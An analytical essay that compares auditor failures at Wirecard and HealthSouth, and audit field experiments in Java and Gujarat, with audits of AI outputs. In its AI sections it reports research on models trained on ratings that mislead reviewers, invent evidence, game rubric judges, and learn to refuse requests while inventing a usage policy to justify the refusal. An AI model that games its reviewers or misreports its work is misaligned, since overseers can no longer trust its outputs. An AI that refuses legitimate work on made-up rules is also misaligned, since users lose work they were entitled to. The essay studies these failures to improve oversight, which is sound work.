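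### Wirecard: forged proof of money in the bank

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, Germany's main share index, in 2018. It claimed that in countries where it lacked a licence, partner firms handled card payments and owed it a commission. It booked most of this supposed business through three partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026).

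The commissions supposedly went into trust accounts in Asia, as security against customers' claims. This gave Wirecard an explanation for reporting large profits without the cash ever reaching its own accounts. On 18 June 2020 the company admitted that €1.9 billion was missing from the trust accounts, and a week later it was insolvent. All the financial documents for these accounts proved to be forgeries, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*. (Recent reports on the trial put the missing sum at €1.7 billion.)

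EY, one of the four largest audit firms, audited Wirecard for about a decade and approved its accounts through the 2018 financial year. Cash is normally one of the easier things to audit, because the auditor can ask the bank to confirm the balance. But the *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that for three years EY did not ask the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee who supposedly managed the accounts.

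A trustee's letter comes from outside the company, but it is independent evidence only if the trustee has no part in what the auditor is checking. Wirecard's trustee was part of the arrangement that EY was supposed to check. A bank is a better source because it knows whether it holds the money and usually has no reason to lie about it. Wirecard later claimed to have moved the money to two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks said that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer.

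EY said in its defence that many people in several countries had conspired to deceive it. That seems to be true, and an auditor cannot be expected to spot every good forgery. But the German audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties. In 2023 it fined the firm €500,000 and banned it from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients for two years.

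Unlike Enron, Wirecard had an insider whose information reached the public. Pav Gill was the company's senior lawyer for Asia, based in Singapore, where a colleague told him in 2018 that finance staff were faking transactions. He started an internal investigation, but managers at headquarters took control of it, and he left under pressure. He and his mother then contacted journalists, and in January 2019 the *Financial Times* published its first article based on his documents.

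The article did not end the fraud. BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded in February by banning new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* journalists on suspicion of market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped that case in 2020. BaFin's own investigations of Wirecard produced no results, even though journalists had already published incriminating material, as the newspaper nd noted in *Über fünf Jahre in U-Haft*. EY approved the 2018 accounts in April 2019, about three months after the first article.

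In October 2019 the *Financial Times* published further documents, which suggested that much of the business in Dubai did not exist. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard hired another large audit firm, KPMG, for a special audit. KPMG tried to trace the partner firms' payments back to real customers and bank transfers. In April 2020 it reported that it had not received enough evidence to say whether the business for 2016 to 2018 existed. EY also demanded better proof of the cash that spring, and the two banks' replies led to the company's collapse.

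Who exposed Wirecard therefore depends on what counts as exposing it. If the credit goes to whoever came first, it belongs to Gill or the *Financial Times*. But auditors were the ones who established that the money was missing, 17 months after the first article and after journalists had told them where to look. Prosecutors date the false accounts from about 2015, so the fraud lasted roughly five years.

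A Munich court has been trying Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other former managers since December 2022. Nobody at the trial disputes that there was a huge fraud, but Braun denies any involvement. He says the business was real and that others, including the fugitive executive Jan Marsalek, stole the proceeds. The presiding judge said in September 2026 that the court had found no sign that the business existed, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026).

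Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's Dubai office, has confirmed the main charges, but by mid-November no document had proved Braun's part beyond doubt. As of 3 December 2026, the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, though further delays were possible, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026).

### HealthSouth: entries too small to attract attention

HealthSouth ran rehabilitation hospitals and clinics from Birmingham, Alabama. In the second quarter of 1996, it was about to miss analysts' profit forecasts by a penny per share, or $7.5 million, and its controller and an accountant closed the gap with false entries, according to conference slides from the Health Care Compliance Association. The gap came back in later quarters because each invented profit raised analysts' next forecast. By 2002 HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, according to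 prosecutors' figures in Accounting Today's *E&Y Files Suit Against HealthSouth*.

HealthSouth's staff put false entries where they would leave little evidence. Hospitals charge a list price, but insurers pay less, so a hospital company has to estimate the difference and subtract it from revenue. When the SEC sued HealthSouth in March 2003, it alleged that staff had lowered this estimate to raise profits, and had chosen it because an estimate produces few documents for an auditor to check. Invented profits also have to be matched by assets, so the staff recorded nonexistent equipment and other property on the books of individual clinics. HealthSouth had more than 2,000 facilities, so even a large total was a modest amount at each one.

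HealthSouth is best known among auditors for the claim that its staff knew how large an entry had to be before Ernst & Young (now EY) would examine it, and kept the false entries smaller. Summaries such as Forensic Legibility's *Case 086* repeat a version of this claim without giving a source, so it is worth checking.

Three pieces of evidence suggest that HealthSouth's accounting staff kept false entries below the size the auditors checked. The SEC alleged that the staff knew the auditors did not question additions below a certain amount to a single facility's property, and kept the false additions under that amount. Michael Vines, a former HealthSouth bookkeeper, said staff kept false items below $5,000 because the auditors looked only at larger ones. The figures for 1996 fit his account. HCCA's slides mention about 1,500 false entries, and if these made up the $7.5 million shortfall, they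 averaged about $5,000 each.

None of this is conclusive. The average does not show how large the largest entries were, and Vines saw only part of the fraud. HealthSouth paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to a database at NYU, so the allegation was not tested at trial in that case. The allegation is probably true of at least some entries, especially those for property and equipment. There is less reason to believe it explains the whole $2.7 billion, much of which depended on estimates.

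Some of the people involved were well placed to know what an auditor would check. William Owens, the controller who later became finance chief and briefly chief executive, had been an Ernst & Young auditor from 1981 to 1986. He and his colleagues could also see each year which entries the auditors asked about.

How well this trick works depends on how the auditor chooses what to examine. Suppose a company records $1 billion of new equipment, of which $7.5 million is invented. An auditor who checks every entry of $5,000 or more, and nothing smaller, will examine the false amount if it is a single entry. If staff split it into slightly more than 1,500 entries of just under $5,000, she will examine none of it.

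But suppose she picks 60 dollars at random from the billion and examines the entry each one belongs to, a common way of weighting a sample towards large amounts. Her chance of picking at least one false dollar is about 36%, whether the $7.5 million is one entry or 1,500. Splitting the false entries therefore does not help them escape this kind of sample, as it would with a fixed cut-off. If she recognises even one small entry as false, the rule on projecting errors onto the whole population gives an estimate of about $17 million in false equipment.

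An auditor who picks a false entry must also recognise that it is false. Ernst & Young sued HealthSouth in 2005, claiming that executives had faked financial documents to deceive it. HealthSouth countersued, claiming that the auditor had either knowingly ignored the fraud or been negligent, according to CFO. Each company had a lot of money at stake in blaming the other. But if Ernst & Young is right about the documents, an auditor who picked a false entry might still have accepted it.

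Ernst & Young also received at least two warnings. In November 1998 an anonymous shareholder apparently sent it a memo alleging bookkeeping violations. HealthSouth's top lawyer reportedly promised an internal investigation, but a congressional committee later found no record of one, according to CFO magazine. Vines sent a more precise warning, an e-mail naming three accounts to check. According to *Healthsouth scandal scholarly articles*, an unsigned summary and therefore a weak source, the auditors took the matter to Owens, who was one of the people running the fraud.

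An investigation into possible insider trading exposed the fraud at HealthSouth. The authorities began looking into trading in the company's shares in August 2002, and people inside the company started to help them, according to slides from HCCA. The SEC sued on 19 March 2003, and Owens pleaded guilty a week later. The fraud had lasted almost seven years. A jury later acquitted the founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, of taking part in it.

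HealthSouth is the closest human parallel to an AI system that adapts to a known check. Its staff kept making false entries but changed their size and location until the audit no longer reached them. Training an AI system on ratings can have a similar effect without anyone planning it. However, Owens could work out the auditors' habits from his own experience, whereas training adapts a system only to checks whose results feed back into the training. It is therefore harder for a system to adapt to an output audit whose results are kept out of training, at least until the developer uses the findings to retrain it.

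### Three kinds of audit failure

Auditors can fail by accepting false evidence, by recognising a problem and letting it pass, or by looking in the wrong place. Wirecard is mainly an example of the first, Enron of the second and HealthSouth of the third, but the cases overlap. Enron also hid side agreements from Andersen, HealthSouth's executives allegedly forged documents, and EY went on accepting Wirecard's evidence after a newspaper had given it good reason for doubt.

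These three failures need different remedies. Examining more items would have helped at HealthSouth, if the auditors had chosen them unpredictably and included small ones. It would have done little at Wirecard, where a larger sample would have meant more forged letters. EY needed evidence from someone outside Wirecard's control, which it could have sought at little expense by asking the bank directly. Neither remedy would have changed much at Enron, where Andersen already had enough information to refuse its approval. Enron needed auditors who were free to say no to a client, and that depends on who hires and pays them.

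For AI, the difference between output audits and developer audits matters because an output audit can fail in the same ways as the Wirecard and HealthSouth audits even if everyone at the developer is honest, whereas a failure like Andersen's requires people with something to lose. An output audit could correctly find that a model misleads its reviewers, and the developer, or an outside auditor who depends on the developer for future work, could still judge the problem acceptable and allow the model's release.

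## The case that audits would miss AI outputs that fool reviewers

HealthSouth's accounting staff had six or seven yearly audits to learn what Ernst & Young checked. An AI system in training gets far more feedback. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small language models for up to 1,200 steps, with at least 1,024 rated outputs per step. A full run therefore involved more than a million ratings and took about five days.

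Pessimists about AI audits argue that a check reveals little about outputs that training has already selected to pass it. Suppose a model makes ten kinds of mistake equally often, and reviewers recognise nine of them. Training makes those nine rare, but it leaves the tenth alone or makes it more common, because reviewers rate it well. An auditor who recognises the same nine kinds would have caught 90% of the model's mistakes before training. Afterwards she catches almost none of those that remain, although her skill has not changed. The value of her audit therefore depends on how many mistakes she recognises that reviewers miss.

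### Where the argument comes from

The closest statement of this view is in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. It examines plans to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The paper argues that optimisation pressure will skew the agents' mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also predicts that many of these mistakes will not resemble human ones, which would make an auditor's experience with people less useful. The paper warns that a misleading safety assessment could then lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system by accident.

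Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the general worry earlier in *What failure looks like*. He wrote that machine learning will increase our ability to "get what we can measure", which could lead to a slow catastrophe. Ryan Greenblatt thinks a mild form of the problem is already visible. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he reports that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. He sees this mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard for a program to check. These are one researcher's observations, but they fit the prediction that problems are most common where checking is weak.

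Training can exploit raters' known preferences, which auditors may well share. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate but heavily hedged one. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes makes models less truthful. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users too much.

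The comparison with corporate fraud comes from other authors. A Tech Policy Press article on what AI companies can learn from Enron covers accountability within companies and Andersen's closeness to its client, not AI outputs. *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik, 2025) applies a theory of fraud to AI, mostly to organisations that use it to deceive. Anyone arguing from the fraud record to audits of AI outputs has to combine these works, and the combined argument has had less scrutiny than its parts.

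### An experiment with human reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings makes a model's mistakes more convincing to people. The researchers used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote code to solve a problem. The researchers compared people's judgements of each model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

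For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. These reviewers could see the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code on tests they wrote. Reviewers earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model had produced the output.

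The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One predicted how people would rate arguments on this task. The other predicted people's general preferences, based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers rewarded code that passed the two simplest available tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

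| Task and training signal | Change in answers approved | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

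Training barely improved the models' correctness in any of the three settings, but reviewers approved more of their answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions do not explain the rise. Laziness does not explain it either, because reviewers used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself misled people far less often when they were wrong.

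After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more plausible. One reviewer agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model made up. The programs became harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 27% of the full set. Training had never used the reviewers' tests, so the model's success on one simple check had carried over to a similar one. An output audit that resembled the original review might fail in the same way.

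Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs could also be misled. But in their experiment, training the model made hurried reviewers worse at catching its errors, while a slower check still found them. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answer to each reading question, and each programming problem came with 34 tests on average. The people who established the reading answers also had not read the model's arguments. An auditor could copy this by working out her own answer before she looks at the model's.

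### A dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that faults in the training had probably inflated the effect. The code cut the reading passages so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore rarely learn which answer was right. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so it could not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

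They repeated the training for the reading task with general preferences, but gave both models the full passage and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. They found no reward hacking, which here means that the training score rises while true performance falls.

This is a serious criticism, but it doesn't undermine the whole result. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and did not redo the human study, in which people did accept more wrong answers from the models they saw. It is unclear how often ordinary training would produce such models. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense programs. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers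 replied that limited information was part of the design, since real reviewers often lack full information too.

The original percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a careful developer should expect. It seems reasonable to conclude only that training tends to reward correctness when raters can check it, and may reward persuasion when they cannot. Even this is not certain, because when Chandna and colleagues restored the cut passages but kept the newer model, the model learned little and reward hacking did not return. They still accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

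### What experiments with AI reviewers add

Most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 use AI judges instead of people, which makes it easier to follow a model throughout its training. In several, a stronger judge that plays no part in training also grades the outputs, much as an output auditor would. These experiments can show whether outputs that fool the reviewer also fool the auditor, at least when both are AI systems.

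Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical and science questions. An AI reviewer marked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as mentioning a particular side effect. Three stronger judges from different AI companies then marked the answers again. The researchers counted how often all three judges rejected a criterion that the reviewer had newly credited since the previous measurement.

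With a weak reviewer, GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that the three judges rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a stronger reviewer, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medicine and between 19% and 28% on science, with no upward trend. The stronger reviewer greatly reduced the problem but did not end it. Pessimists can cite the growing number of false credits under the weak reviewer, but the three judges noticed them and would have had plenty to report if they had been auditing the model.

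The mistakes were also fairly predictable. Reviewers gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or addressed roughly the right topic. The proportions of these mistakes barely changed during training and were similar for weak and strong reviewers. At least in this experiment, training produced more false credits but no new kinds, so an auditor could have learned which mistakes to check for.

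An auditor who used the same rubric could still have missed a different problem. Even with the stronger reviewer, AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that ignored it preferred the original. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubric mostly rewarded what an answer included, so careful marking did not reveal the decline.

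The results of Liu and colleagues are worse for auditors. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the auditor and trained smaller AI reviewers to imitate its judgements. Some reviewers gave a score without reasoning first. Models trained with these soon began to score well with the reviewer while their scores from the auditor fell, which revealed the problem. Other reviewers reasoned before scoring, as the auditor did. Models trained with these cheated in ways that earned high scores from the auditor as well.

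The models had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then declare the refusal appropriate. GPT-OSS-120B gave such answers high marks, as did GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative writing questions of Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, a small model using this trick beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The better reviewers had in effect produced outputs that the auditor was worse at catching, possibly because these reviewers had learned from the auditor's reasoning and shared its blind spots. But the trick would hardly fool a person who had asked for a story, and the researchers found it by reading the answers.

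This exposes a weakness in a common way of measuring reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, checks for a growing gap between the scores of the judge used in training and those of a stronger judge from another model family. If the same trick raises both judges' scores, the gap need not grow. The paper cautions that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

Persuasion can carry over to new audiences too. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), small models that learned to persuade one AI system also became better at persuading two others. This improvement need not involve deception, since part of what the models learned was to provide more information. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) gives a clearer warning, because it found that persuasive language in solutions to mathematics problems raised AI judges' scores without making the solutions more correct.

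Some reviewer mistakes do more harm than others. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checks and concluded that random errors mostly slow training down, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can ruin it. In one study they cite, a model still reached 72% on a mathematics test after researchers had reversed the ratings on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without the reversals. In another, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and training drove accuracy from 86% to below 1%. A developer therefore cannot tell from its reviewers' error rate alone how much harm their mistakes will do.

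Many of the exploits in these studies are crude. Gupta and Joshi describe a model whose outputs almost all became the words "Thought Process:", and training runs that ended in mostly empty answers. Any human auditor would notice these failures, which counts against the strongest pessimism about audits. But researchers can only report the exploits they notice, so the record overrepresents crude ones, just as fraud statistics overrepresent exposed frauds.

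There are other reasons to be cautious about the pessimistic view. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared six publicly available models from different stages of training and found no evidence that preference training consistently increases faking, though six models is a small sample. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says that people can still check the work of current models well enough to establish what went wrong. On that view, the real difficulty begins when models do work too complex for us to understand.

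### How many checks it takes to raise an alarm

A simple calculation shows why the auditor's advantage over the reviewer matters so much. Suppose a share *p* of a model's outputs fools reviewers, and an auditor who examines such an output recognises it with probability *d*. Each randomly chosen check then raises an alarm with probability *pd*. If the checks are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *pd*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one alarm is

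1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*

The table gives this chance when 5% of outputs fool reviewers.

| Auditor's chance of recognising a misleading output | 200 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 39% | 99% |

An auditor who recognises half of the misleading outputs will almost certainly raise an alarm within 200 checks. One who recognises 1% of them has about a 10% chance of doing so, and would need about 10,000 checks to match the first auditor. A property lawyer who spends an afternoon on each lease summary would finish 200 checks in less than a year, but 10,000 would take her about 45 years.

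In the formula, doubling the sample helps about as much as doubling the auditor's chance of recognising a misleading output. In practice, a developer has to pay for every extra check, while training on reviewers' ratings can sharply reduce the auditor's chance without anyone noticing. If that chance falls to zero, the audit will miss every misleading output, however large the sample.

The calculation is also too optimistic if the checks are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the auditor knows how to spot the model's trick, in which case she recognises half of the misleading outputs she sees. Otherwise, she recognises none. Her average chance of recognising a misleading output is then 25%, and the formula predicts about a 92% chance of an alarm within 200 checks. The true chance is about 50%, and examining more outputs would not raise it further.

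Adding auditors helps only if they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine of the most advanced AI judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth only about two independent votes. An output audit by a large panel of AI judges might therefore be much weaker than its size suggests.

Nobody knows what the auditor's chance would be in practice. The figure of 0.01 is an assumption chosen to illustrate the problem, and the human experiment suggests that the real figure could be a good deal higher. Even after training, reviewers given three minutes rejected about 30% to 35% of the wrong answers on the reading task. If a second reviewer's mistakes were independent of the first's, her chance would be about 0.3, and 200 checks would raise an alarm about 95% of the time. Some of those rejections must have been lucky guesses, since there were only two answers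 to choose from. But the chance would be very low only if people's blind spots overlapped heavily, which the experiment did not measure.

Finding one misleading output may not be enough either, because an auditor could reasonably put it down to ordinary error. If 5% of outputs are misleading, an auditor who recognises half of them will find five on average in 200 checks, which might be enough to suggest a pattern. An auditor who recognises 1% of them will find about one in every ten audits of that size.

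### Misleading people without intent

One objection to the comparison is that fraud requires intent, which an AI system may not have. In a typical American civil case, a plaintiff who alleges fraud must show that the defendant made a false statement about something material, knew it was false or did not care whether it was, and meant the plaintiff to rely on it. The plaintiff must also have relied on it and suffered a loss. An AI output can be false and material, and someone can lose money by relying on it, even if the system has no knowledge or intent.

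That difference matters much less for detection than for blame. An output auditor needs to find out whether a lease summary is wrong, and can do that without knowing why. Selection by ratings can produce such errors even if nobody intends them.

Auditors often explain fraud with the fraud triangle, which comes from the criminologist Donald Cressey's work on embezzlers in the 1950s. In this model, people commit fraud when they have a pressure to do so, an opportunity and a way to rationalise it. Zweers and colleagues add a fourth condition for AI, technical opacity, and call the result the AI-Fraud Diamond. In their version, pressure comes from an organisation's targets, opportunity from weak oversight, and rationalisation from shared excuses such as efficiency. Opacity means that even a diligent overseer may be unable to tell what the system is doing.

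Zweers and colleagues give a useful example of selection without intent, in which a hospital billing system learns that exaggerated diagnoses bring in higher payments and begins to overcharge, though nobody has told it to. But the evidence for the diamond is thin. They interviewed four professionals with backgrounds at two large audit firms, and two of the four thought opacity was another form of opportunity. Nobody has yet tested the framework in a real audit. The paper also defines AI fraud as intentional misuse while allowing that it can arise without clear human intent, so the boundary between fraud and malfunction remains unclear.

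The original fraud triangle only partly fits AI outputs that fool reviewers. The training reward corresponds to pressure and reviewers' blind spots to opportunity, but nothing corresponds to rationalisation. This probably strengthens the pessimistic case. Many people who could get away with fraud do not commit it, partly because they could not justify it to themselves. Training has no such restraint, and a misleading answer earns the same reward as an honest one with the same rating.

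The absence of intent could also help auditors, because a model that isn't trying to deceive anyone has no reason to organise a cover-up. When EY asked for proof of Wirecard's money, people forged the evidence. If an auditor asks a model which clause supports its summary of a lease, the model may correct itself or give a different answer each time she asks, and either would be a useful warning.

Some evidence suggests that such questions work if the auditor asks them carefully. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that, in every scenario tested, language models were less likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one when someone argued against it. A changed answer is therefore a sign, though not proof, that the first one was wrong. But casual, assertive objections changed the models' answers about 85% of the time, whether the original answer was right or wrong, so an auditor who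 merely sounds confident will learn little from the reply.

Follow-up questions also become less useful if reviewers ask them during training, because training then selects for convincing replies to them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training made the models' arguments for wrong answers more consistent, without any plan to deceive anyone. An auditor should therefore learn more from questions that reviewers rarely asked during training.

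Finally, a lack of intent might make misleading outputs harder to detect from inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether an output is bad. In earlier research, such a probe scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code when a certain trigger appeared. On the models that had learned from ratings to mislead reviewers, the probe did little better than chance. The dispute over how those models were trained applies here too, and a better probe might succeed. Still, a method that finds objectives or biases researchers have planted may not find errors that ordinary training produces. The same caution applies to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents an automated detector and a test bed of AI reviewers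 with known, planted biases.

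## The case that fraud statistics understate what audits do

Defenders of financial auditing point out that counting exposed frauds leaves out the frauds that audits deterred and the false entries that companies corrected while their accounts were still in draft. They add that finding fraud is only part of an external auditor's job.

An audit can deter a fraud that it would probably have missed. Suppose a finance chief would gain $2 million from falsifying accounts and lose $10 million if she were exposed. She can expect to profit only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. Without an audit, she puts that chance at 15%, so the fraud seems worthwhile. If an audit adds ten percentage points, she expects to lose money and leaves the accounts alone. The auditor would have caught her only about one time in ten, but the audit still prevented the fraud, and counts of exposed frauds will not include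 it. Few people calculate this explicitly, but many presumably have some sense of the odds.

Researchers can't easily measure how much fraud audits deter among large companies. Every US public company must have an audit, so there is no unaudited group for comparison, and corrections to draft accounts usually stay private. The best evidence comes from two field experiments outside corporate finance. In both, researchers changed the audits at random and measured misconduct without relying on the auditors' reports.

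### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) describes an experiment he ran in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using a grant from a national programme for small local projects. The grant was typically about $8,800, more than an ordinary village's annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. Its members could steal by billing for rocks that never arrived or for the wages of neighbours who had worked for free.

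The government's audit agency normally audited about 4% of these projects. After the villages had won their grants but before they started building, Olken told 283 of them that an audit was certain. The auditors would read out their findings at a public village meeting. The other 325 villages kept the usual 4% chance. Olken assigned whole subdistricts to one group or the other, because officials might have become more careful if they knew auditors were visiting the next village.

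To measure theft, he sent engineers to dig ten small holes in each finished road and estimate how much material it contained. His team also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand and rock are lost on any building site, so he built four short test roads to find out how much. He then compared what each village said it had spent with what the road should have cost.

About 27.7% of reported road spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. Olken estimates that making an audit certain reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or roughly 30%. His estimates range from 4.8 to 9.1 points, depending on the statistical method and on whether he counts extras such as culverts and retaining walls. The lowest estimate could be due to chance, but most of the others are between 7.6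 and 9.1.

The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits took place. Some villages had already been audited during construction, to show that the threat was real, but their missing spending did not differ significantly from that of villages still waiting for their first audit. The reduction also appeared at every level of theft, so the audits discouraged heavy offenders as well as petty ones.

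The auditors proved very little fraud. They reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but most of these problems were procedural, such as missing receipts or purchases without proper competing bids. Olken considers this kind of evidence too weak for a prosecution. The audits still cut missing spending by nearly a third, so judging them by the frauds they proved would have made them look like a failure. This is the clearest support for the view that exposure counts understate what audits do.

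Olken also tested something closer to a tip line. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where road builders had to account for their spending. In others, the team sent anonymous comment forms with the invitations. Attendance rose by about 40%, and villagers returned about 140 completed forms per meeting. But overall missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Tips expose far more corporate fraud than external audits do, yet in these villages the threat of an audit prevented more theft than the invitations and comment forms did. The comparison is imperfect, because most villagers had no inside knowledge of the accounts. The forms also worked better in villages where schools handed them out, which kept local officials from steering the forms to their supporters.

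### What the threat of an audit left in place

Nearly 20% of the spending was still missing in villages that were certain to be audited. Olken suggests that these audits did not make punishment certain, since prosecutions of village officials were rare. The effect was largest where the village head faced an election within the next two years, and Olken's estimates imply that missing spending in those audited villages fell to about 6%. Audits seem to deter people mainly when they expect the findings to harm them.

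Some of the people running the projects may also have switched to hiring relatives, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials 8 points more likely. On average, 30% of households had such work. Hiring relatives is not always corrupt, since they may be more reliable workers. But Olken found some evidence that it was corrupt here, such as officials' relatives more often getting the better-paid skilled jobs.

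Applying these figures to large companies is risky, but a rough calculation shows what might be missing from the fraud statistics. Dyck and colleagues estimated that about 10% of large US companies were committing securities fraud in any given year. If audits had deterred fraud at these companies as much as they reduced theft in Java, about 14% would have been committing it without audits (10% / 0.7). Audits would then have prevented fraud at about 4% of companies, roughly five times the 0.8% where auditors later helped expose a fraud.

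The calculation could be badly wrong in either direction. Olken measured missing money, not the number of offenders, and a chief executive with millions in share options may respond to an audit differently from a village official. His experiment also compared villages that were certain to be audited with villages that were very unlikely to be. Public companies are already audited every year, so his result is much better evidence of what would happen if audits stopped than of what a better audit would add. The large frauds at Enron and Wirecard took place even though the managers knew that auditors would come every year.

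### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The auditors in Java worked for the government, and the villages had no say in choosing them. Most companies pay their own auditors, as Enron paid Andersen. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to test what happens when auditors no longer depend on the businesses they audit.

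Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants have had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant science or engineering degrees and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

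Plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors cannot have taken them all. In a report for one of the study's funders, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers add that several auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business. These auditors said they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

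The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them in the existing system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund. The flat fee was 45,000 rupees per audit (about $960), enough to cover the work. Plants in the existing system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average.
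3. They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning.
4. In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to how closely their figures matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the existing system, auditors wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The reforms cut such false reports by 80%, to about 6%. The change was especially clear for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Auditors hired by the plants reported 73% of particulate readings as just below the limit, but re-checks of the same plants found only 19% there. Under the reformed system, the figures were 39% and 14%, so some auditors were probably still altering their results.

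The same audit firms reported more accurately when they no longer had to please the plant and someone might repeat their measurements. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference in reporting remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. In waste water, a standard measure of organic pollution fell from about 300 to 150 milligrams per litre. Average particulates fell from over 250 parts per million to under 200, still above the limit of 150. The researchers think plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive honest reports and act on them. The regulator often penalised plants when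 it had good evidence, and reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

### More checks or more independent ones

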